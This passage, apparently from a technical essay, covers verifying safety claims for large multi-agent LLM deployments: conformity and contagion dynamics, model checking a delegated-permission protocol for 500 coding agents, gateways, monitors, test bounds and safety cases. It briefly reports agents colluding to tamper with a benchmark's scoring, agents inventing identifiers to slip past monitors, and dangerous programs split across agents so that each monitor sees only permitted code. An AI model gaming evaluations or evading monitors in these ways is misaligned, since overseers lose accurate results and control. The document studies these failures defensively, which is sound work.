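In a small group, the word that happens to get ahead early usually wins, and the first choices reflect the agents' initial preferences. In a large group, these accidents average out, and the way agents respond to their memories decides the result. Larger groups are therefore more predictable, but their predictable outcome can differ from the usual outcome in a small group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found a similar pattern for the critical mass, which rises or falls with group size, depending on the language model and the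 words, and levels off once the group is large enough.

The critical mass also depends on how the agents are connected. Passaro and colleagues simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents on different networks and measured the critical mass with 10,000. On the most uneven network, the median critical mass was 16% when the committed agents were placed at random, but ranged from 3% to 35% depending on how well connected they were. For most of the language models, networked groups were easier to tip than groups in which any two agents could meet. Testing without the real network can therefore make a deployment look more robust than it is.

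Each of these studies used copies of one language model in a simple game, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so the exact thresholds probably don't apply to current agents with real tasks. But large populations already exist. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring. They describe it only briefly and don't say whether a dozen agents would have done the same.

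### When a group gets stuck

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent saw the opinions of all the others and stated its own. For almost all models and opinions, the probability that it chose opinion A fitted one formula:

P = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

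Here m is the share of agents that hold A minus the share that hold B, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their own bias towards A. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.

With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time. But if 47 of 50 agents hold B, the next agent chooses A only about 6% of the time, which is just enough to keep the number of A supporters near three. The group stays with an opinion that its members would not choose on their own. It would leave B only if about a dozen agents switched to A at nearly the same time. With the same β and h, a group of three would get from all B to all A in about 60 updates on average, so a small test would suggest that the group corrects itself.

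A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the bias is not too strong. For one version of Google's Gemma model, more than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition. The group's history also matters. In one run, 35 agents with a fixed opinion joined a group of 50, and the group kept that opinion after they left. A check that always starts from an even split would miss this.

Larger groups can also fail to agree at all. De Marzo and colleagues found earlier that β can fall as a group grows, and that no consensus forms once β drops below 1. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this to agents in large groups becoming worse at telling which opinion is in the majority. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on a number. Even without misbehaving agents, agreement was unreliable and became rarer as the groups grew.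 Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions rather than wrong values, so a check of safety properties alone would have missed them.

Classical theory shows that an algorithm can guarantee agreement if all agents can communicate directly and fewer than a third of them misbehave. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that prompted agents can fail to agree even when the share that misbehaves is well below a third. Agents that improvise their replies may not follow an algorithm that guarantees agreement.

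### Contagion and amplification

A false claim that spreads from agent to agent dies out if each believer convinces fewer than one other agent on average, but it can spread through a large population if that average is above 1. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number. It equals the number of other agents each believer contacts multiplied by the probability that a contact adopts the claim.

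Suppose each believer contacts four other agents, and each of them adopts the claim with a probability of 20%. Each believer then convinces 0.8 others on average, and one initial believer leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 believers, counting the first. With six contacts, each believer convinces 1.2 others on average. The claim still dies out by chance in about 63% of cases, but otherwise it keeps spreading until there are no new agents left to reach.

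With two agents, each has only one possible contact, so the number of contacts times the probability of passing on the claim can never exceed 1. If every agent contacts all the others and the probability is 5%, the product first exceeds 1 with 22 agents. An untimed model without probabilities can't show this change, because it allows the claim to spread to everyone at any population size, whether the probability is 5% or one in a million.

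The calculation assumes that each contact has the same effect, however many agents already believe the claim. De Marzo and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption is often wrong for language-model agents. An opinion that one agent cannot spread may take over once a large minority holds it, so a test that starts with a single believer could underestimate the danger.

Errors can also grow along a chain of agents. Suppose each agent adds a 10% safety margin to the cost estimate it receives. The estimate is 21% too high after two agents, 95% too high after seven, and more than double the true cost after eight. After 20, it is 6.7 times the true cost. The invariant "no estimate is more than double the true cost" therefore passes every check with up to seven agents in the chain. If each agent instead removed part of the error it received, the error would shrink along the chain.

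Agents do not always make such corrections. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of larger language models reached almost complete consensus and corrected very few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. The number of agents may also matter. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) reports that claims that received early attention attracted a disproportionate share of later activity, and that this effect strengthened as the system grew. The growth measured between two agents may therefore underestimate the growth among 500.

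### More agents or a different model

Adding agents to a discrete model, one with separate steps but no clock or probabilities, helps only if the failure depends on which steps are possible. If it depends on how long steps take or how likely they are, the model needs that information too:

| Failure | Would more agents in a discrete model reveal it? | What the model also needs |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches 1,024 | Yes, with 1,024 agents | Nothing |
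| An estimate more than doubles | Yes, with eight agents in a chain | Nothing |
| Cassandra nodes mark live nodes as dead | No, the result is the same at every size | Processing times, message rates and timeouts |
| A group stays with an opinion its members disfavour | It shows only that this is possible | The probability of each choice, given the others' opinions |
| A false claim spreads widely | It shows only that this is possible | The number of contacts and the probability of adoption |

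The richer model does not have to be large. Three nodes are enough for the Cassandra failure if a message arrives at every clock tick and takes four ticks to process. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, the agents were interchangeable and had no memory, so the group's state is just the number of agents that hold A. A group of 500 therefore has only 501 states, and a probabilistic checker can calculate how long it is likely to stay stuck. Agents with memories need more states, but Flint and colleagues could predict the results of their large groups with equations for the share of agents in each memory state. These equations leave out chance, so they do not work for small groups.

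The right numbers are hard to find. The four ticks come from processing times in large clusters, and β can change with the size of the group, so measurements on a few agents may not apply to 500. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues warn that extrapolating from four to eight nodes may fail because the symptoms have not yet appeared at that size. The engineer therefore needs measurements near the real size, or at least at several sizes, to see whether the numbers are still changing.

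## Judging a claim about 500 agents from a two-agent check

In this invented case, a company runs 500 coding agents that share its software repositories. Each repository has an owner, an agent that may merge changes into it. The owner can give another agent permission to merge, and any agent with the permission can pass it on. An agent can also withdraw a permission it gave, and every agent that got the permission through that grant should then lose it too.

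Before launch, the company's engineers write a TLA+ model of these rules with two agents and one repository. TLC explores every run of up to 12 steps and finds no violation. The company announces that formal verification has ruled out the misuse of delegated permissions among its 500 agents. Published checks are not much larger. In AgentThread, Zheng and colleagues also stopped at 12 operations, and their model of A2A had four agents.

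### From the announcement to the model

The announcement is about misuse, but TLC checked only the narrower invariant that every agent that can merge has a permission that leads back to the owner through permissions still in force. An agent that uses a valid permission to merge harmful code does not violate this invariant.

An omission from the model matters if it hides a way for permissions to change. The model does not represent the code in the repository, which is harmless here because no delegation rule depends on the code. But it treats a withdrawal as a single step, while the real software sends messages that may arrive late, and an agent could pass the permission on in the meantime. The permission server never restarts in the model, so no run restores an outdated list of permissions from a backup. A real agent might also bypass the server with an access token left in a configuration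 file.

Engineers sometimes simplify a model only because the search takes too long. In TraceFix, five of the 29 repair attempts followed a search that ran out of time. These repairs allowed fewer queued messages or simplified how agents retry failed calls. Xia and colleagues warn that the result is valid for the simplified protocol but may no longer cover behaviour the task needed.

The 12-step horizon is long enough to cover every state the model can reach. The software does not give the permission to an agent that already has it, so the model has only two reachable states, one where the non-owner agent has the permission and one where it does not. One step leads from either state to the other, and a 12-step run just gives and withdraws the same permission six times. The engineers can therefore drop the limit on steps from their claim.

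The cutoff theorems for copies of a finite template don't apply, because each agent's state includes the name of the agent that gave it the permission. Among 500 agents, that could be any of the 499 others, so the template's number of states grows with the number of agents.

The engineers then add a third agent, C, and TLC finds a violation after three steps. A gives the permission to B, B passes it to C, and A withdraws it from B. The software removes B's permission but leaves C's in place. A longer search with two agents could not have found this violation, because two agents cannot form a chain of two delegations.

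The engineers change the software so that a withdrawal also removes every permission further down the chain. They check the repaired model with three, four, five and six agents. The searches cover 6, 29, 212 and 2,117 states and find no violation. Reaching the farthest state, in which every agent has the permission, takes one delegation for each agent except the owner. Twelve steps are therefore enough to reach every state with up to 13 agents, but 500 agents need 499 steps.

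Checking the model with more agents would not rule out failures that don't violate the invariant. For example, an agent without the permission can persuade one that has it to merge a harmful change. The server may also respond too slowly if all 500 agents ask for permissions at once, but the model has no clock, so it can't represent the delay.

### Claims of rising strength

The company could make any of the following claims, each stronger than the one above it:

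| Claim | Evidence it needs | Status in this case |
|---|---|---|
| TLC found no violation in the two-agent model within 12 steps | The output of the check | Supported |
| The two-agent model never violates the invariant | A search that ends because no new states remain | Supported |
| The model never violates the invariant with up to six agents | A finished search at every size | False before the repair, supported after it |
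| The model never violates the invariant with any number of agents | A cutoff theorem or an inductive proof | False before the repair, provable after it |
| The running software never violates the invariant | Evidence that the software can take no relevant step that the model lacks | Not supported |
| The deployment is safe | An account of how the deployment could cause harm, with evidence on each possibility for as long as it runs | Not supported |

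The original check supports only the two claims about the two-agent model. The company's announcement was about running software and misuse in general, so the company claimed more than the engineers could support even after the repair.

A short inductive proof covers the repaired model for any number of agents. At the start, only the owner has the permission, so the invariant holds. An agent can pass the permission on only while holding it, so the new holder's chain also leads back to the owner. A withdrawal removes the permission from one agent and from every agent whose chain runs through that agent, and leaves the other chains intact. No step can break the invariant, whether there are six agents or 500.

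The proof still treats a withdrawal as a single step. If the software removes permissions one message at a time, the engineers have to add the messages to the model and look for a new proof. They also have to deal with restarts and stray access tokens before they can claim anything about the running software. Successfully replaying the model's ordinary runs on that software would not show that the model includes every step.

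### Restricting the deployment

The inductive proof was easy because the rules are simple. If the engineers cannot find a proof for a more complicated protocol, they may be able to change the deployment so that an existing argument covers it.

The company could restrict delegation. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes several ways, such as passing on only some of an agent's rights, limiting the length of a chain, or requiring several principals to approve. If the company allowed only one delegation per chain, B could not pass the permission to C, and the three-agent failure would disappear. But limiting chain length does not establish a cutoff for the number of agents. The owner could still give the permission directly to 499 agents, so a fault in a list with room for 100 names would appear only with more than 100 recipients.

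Fixed roles can limit how many agents a check has to cover. *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* (Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato, 2013) studies systems in which members of *administrative roles* can add users to other roles or remove them. It proves that with k administrative roles, a check never has to track more than k+1 users who change roles, even if the system has thousands.

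The proof starts with a run in which one user, the target, obtains a forbidden role. Other users matter only because every role change requires someone in the right administrative role. If a helper was never the only member of a role when a step required it, the proof deletes all of that helper's role changes. Each remaining helper was the only member of a required role for at least one step. After the last such step, the helper can stay in that role, so no later helper can be its only member. This leaves at most one helper for each administrative role, plus the target.

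Suppose the company replaces free delegation with a system that has two administrative roles, lead and security officer. At most three agents then need to change roles in the model. Agents that never change roles can still matter because of the roles they start with, but three agents for each starting combination of roles are enough. If the 500 agents start with four different combinations, the model needs at most 12 agents. If the company also fixes who holds the administrative roles, the engineers can follow one agent at a time.

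The theorem applies only if the company accepts its conditions. A rule for giving an agent a role may depend on which roles that agent already has, but not on the roles of third parties. An administrator must be able to remove a role no matter who assigned it, whereas in the original protocol only the agent that gave a permission could withdraw it. The theorem covers only whether an agent can obtain a certain role. It can show that no agent becomes both author and reviewer, but not that two agents never become reviewers at the same time. If every new repository brings its own administrative roles, k grows with the number of repositories.

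The company can also keep the problem small by isolating groups of agents. Suppose it divides the agents into 250 pairs, each with its own repositories, credentials and budget, so that no pair can affect another. The engineers can take any run of the whole deployment, delete the steps of 498 agents, and still have a possible run of the remaining pair. A finished two-agent check then covers the invariant for every pair. The original fault in withdrawals would do no harm, because it needs a third agent and no pair has one.

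A shared resource destroys this argument. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a coordinator may make two payments and assigns one to each of two workers:

1. Worker B makes its payment.
2. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller assumes that A has failed and returns A's unit to the common budget.
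4. B receives the returned unit and makes a second payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The workers have made three payments with permission for two, although every allocation looked valid. If A and B belonged to separate groups, checking each group alone would miss this because the fault is in their shared budget. Waiting longer before returning the unit does not fix the problem because the controller cannot tell a lost reply from a payment that never happened.

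Zhu and Wang restore the isolation by giving each branch units that only it can spend. A unit stays reserved until the controller has proof of what happened to the payment. As a result, one branch may run out of units while another has more than it needs, and a unit may stay reserved forever if nobody can establish the payment's outcome. Zhu and Wang also prove that keeping an unassigned unit available to all branches risks overspending if the branches can lose contact with one another.

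Groups of coding agents can share code as well as a budget. If two groups use the same library, an agent in one group can change the library's build script, and the other group's agents may then run that script with their own credentials. The company would have to give each group a fixed copy of the library or include changes to the library in the model.

### Enforcing the invariant at run time

The company can also route all merges and permission changes through a *gateway*, a program that carries out a request only if the invariant will still hold afterwards. If the invariant holds at the start, it then holds by induction with any number of agents and after any number of steps.

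This guarantee depends on *complete mediation*, meaning that agents have no other way to perform the protected action. Zhu and Wang state this assumption. One access token in a configuration file would violate it. The gateway also needs current information. If two gateways use separate copies of the budget and both copies show one payment left, each will approve a payment. They need either a shared record that handles one request at a time or separate shares of the budget.

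In 864 monitored runs of TraceFix with two language models, the software itself allowed only one agent at a time to hold a lock, and Xia and colleagues recorded no lock violations. Agents that coordinated only by chat committed 2,419 violations in the same number of runs.

But the monitor did not enforce the order of steps, and 8.8% of the runs with the stronger model still ended with agents stuck or looping. A stricter program that handled every lock and message for the agents reduced this to 4.5%. But it also reduced the share of runs that met all their objectives from 81.5% to 44.7%, because it could not adapt when a tool failed.

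An action may also do harm without breaking any rule. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a system that checks delegated actions against an agent's rights and against what has already happened in the session. Without these checks, all 544 attempts to steal data succeeded, and with them none did. But 60.4% of the 510 attacks that cause harm directly still succeeded. Each of these was a single action within the agent's rights, so to stop it the system would have had to examine the details of the request. In the company's case, an agent with permission to merge could still merge a change that deletes customer data.

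Agents can also cause harm together when each one runs only a permitted program. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that any forbidden program can be built by combining two permitted ones. One agent runs a program that encodes the input, and another runs a program that decodes it and does the rest. If each agent has its own monitor, each monitor checks only a permitted program. A monitor with access to both agents could in principle combine the two programs, but it would still have to determine what the combination does, and no algorithm can do this for every program.

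A gateway may have to rely on claims about the past, such as "the tests passed". In Ghosh's *PCM* (2026), agents support such claims with evidence from a log they cannot alter. In a benchmark with 712 false claims, the system accepted only ten, all based on outdated evidence. The tests had passed, but then someone changed the code and they failed. The log doesn't show whether a past result still holds, so a merge gateway should run the tests on the exact version it is about to merge. The system also depends entirely on the program that signs the log, so the company has to protect that program from its agents.

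Blocking an action can lead an agent to try something else. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service tasks in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often invented user identifiers to get past the checks. Nobody has replicated these figures, and the study used only two open-weight models. The study still gives the company a reason to count completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

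### Testing at full size

Tests with all 500 agents include the delays, restarts and conversations that the model leaves out, but they cannot provide certainty. Franco and Gershenson construct an agent that remembers its last L values, each between 0 and B, and goes through every possible combination before repeating one. Someone who can only run the agent must observe at least (B+1)^L + L − 1 different memory contents to rule out a dangerous action. If the agent remembers ten values between 0 and 9, that is about ten billion. This is an artificial worst case, but it explains why tests that find no failures in an agent with a large memory support only statistical claims.

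Suppose a test run consists of 500 agents working for one day, and each run has the same probability p of failing. If the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n runs would all be clean less than 5% of the time.

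The bound is often weaker than you might expect from a perfect score. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), agents that followed a structured protocol reached agreement in all 30 trials with each of two language models, but the true failure rate for either model could still be almost 10%. The 864 TraceFix runs without a lock violation give a bound of about 0.35% if they are treated as independent. But the runs repeated the same 48 tasks, most with three to seven agents, so this bound does not apply to a deployment of 500.

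For the coding company, 300 clean days would give an upper bound of 1% a day. A bound of 0.1% would take 3,000 days, or more than eight years. The company could replace the 300-day test by running ten separate copies of the deployment for 30 days, but the copies would not be fully independent if they used the same language model and similar tasks. A weakness that the tasks never trigger would remain hidden in all ten. Short tests also miss failures that appear only after agents have accumulated months of notes.

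The bound also applies only to the kind of work the tests covered. One of Franco and Gershenson's definitions of approximate safety has the same limitation. It requires that inputs drawn from expected use rarely lead to a dangerous action within a fixed number of steps. They point out that this measure is useless against an attacker, who can search for the rare inputs that cause one.

### Why tests of pairs scale badly

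Testing two agents at a time is much cheaper, but a deployment contains many pairs. Five hundred agents form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 of them. Suppose each pair has a risk of 1 in 100,000 of causing a failure on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that no pair fails is

(1 − 1/100,000)^124,750 ≈ 0.29

so the daily chance of at least one failure is about 71%.

Even showing that the risk per pair is this low would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, each with one pair working for one day. To bring the daily chance of any failure down to 1%, the risk per pair would have to be about 1 in 12 million, and showing that would take about 37 million such tests.

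The 71% depends on pairs failing independently. If one malicious document can mislead many agents at once, failures will cluster. Most days may then pass without a failure, while thousands of pairs fail together on a bad day. The average remains about 1.25 failing pairs a day.

The number of pairs that interact also matters. If each agent works with only ten others, there are 2,500 active pairs, and the daily chance of a failure drops to about 2.5%. Limiting contacts can therefore reduce the risk even if the agents do not improve.

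If an exhaustive check proves that a failure is impossible for every pair, the total risk from pairs is zero within the check's model, however many pairs there are. But neither tests nor proofs about pairs can rule out failures that need three agents, such as the faulty withdrawal, and 500 agents form more than 20 million groups of three.

Approving agents individually does not help either. Franco and Gershenson prove this with two senders and two receivers. Sender 1 sends a 1, and sender 2 sends a 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it gets a 1, and receiver 2 does so if it gets a 2. Each agent is safe alone. Sender 1 is also safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 with receiver 1, so a list of approved agents that allows all safe pairs must include all four. But that list also allows sender 1 to work with receiver 1, which is unsafe.

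### What the company should disclose

A reader can judge the company's claim only with the following information:

- The exact claim, and the decision that it is meant to support.
- The invariant, in formal notation and in plain language.
- What one step of the model represents, what the language models may do in it, and which faults, attacks and other events it omits.
- The number of agents, repositories and messages in the model, and what the checker does when a run exceeds one of these limits.
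- The horizon, and whether the search ended because it found no new states.
- The argument for larger numbers of agents, with its conditions, or a statement that there is none.
- Every size that the engineers checked, including the sizes at which they found violations, and the repairs they made.
- The evidence that the running software follows the model, and any known way around the gateway.
- For tests, the number, length and size of the runs, what they had in common, and the resulting upper bound.
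- The parts of the system that the company relies on but has not checked.
- The software versions, and the changes that would make the result out of date.

How the checker handles a limit can greatly change what a clean result shows. Xia and colleagues made the limit on waiting messages an invariant, so TLC reported a violation whenever a queue exceeded the limit, instead of skipping whatever lay beyond it. A clean result therefore also showed that no run in the model exceeded the limit.

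Much of the list matches recent guidance on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) advises reviewers to ask for the purpose of the case, the risks it covers, a definition of the safety property, models of the system and its environment, and how long the case is valid.

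The reviewers had trouble with several of these points in Google DeepMind's case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The case did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether it covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. The reviewers also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The coding company's announcement similarly does not mention that the checked model contained two agents. The system description for a bounded check therefore has to include the number of agents and the horizon.

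Other guidance focuses on assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework only 50% on this criterion because the company acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but did not specify them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example case that lists things a company called RobotCorp relies on but does not assure, such as the underlying Gemini model, the internet and the person who makes the final decision. The coding company could list its language model, its cloud provider and the service that stores its credentials.

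Zhu and Wang's paper is a good example for this part of a report. It lists nine numbered assumptions and the failures it excludes. It also describes how agents could overspend if any one of four conditions behind its spending limit failed alone. A reader can compare such a list with a real deployment point by point.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the broader criticism that safety cases for advanced AI usually justify a finished system just before release, whereas in industries such as aerospace the case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. By that standard, one clean check before launch is a small part of the evidence. The company would also have to show how the possibility of misuse influenced its design decisions, such as limiting delegation, and how it will respond to problems after launch.

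The coding company should also specify when its result expires. Zheng and Zhang call their findings "versioned evidence" because agent protocols change quickly. The company should repeat its analysis when it changes how withdrawals work, adds another way to merge code, or connects a new service that several groups share. Adding a 501st agent would not affect the inductive proof, which covers any number of agents. But the upper bound comes from tests with 500 agents, so the company would need new tests before applying it to a much larger deployment.
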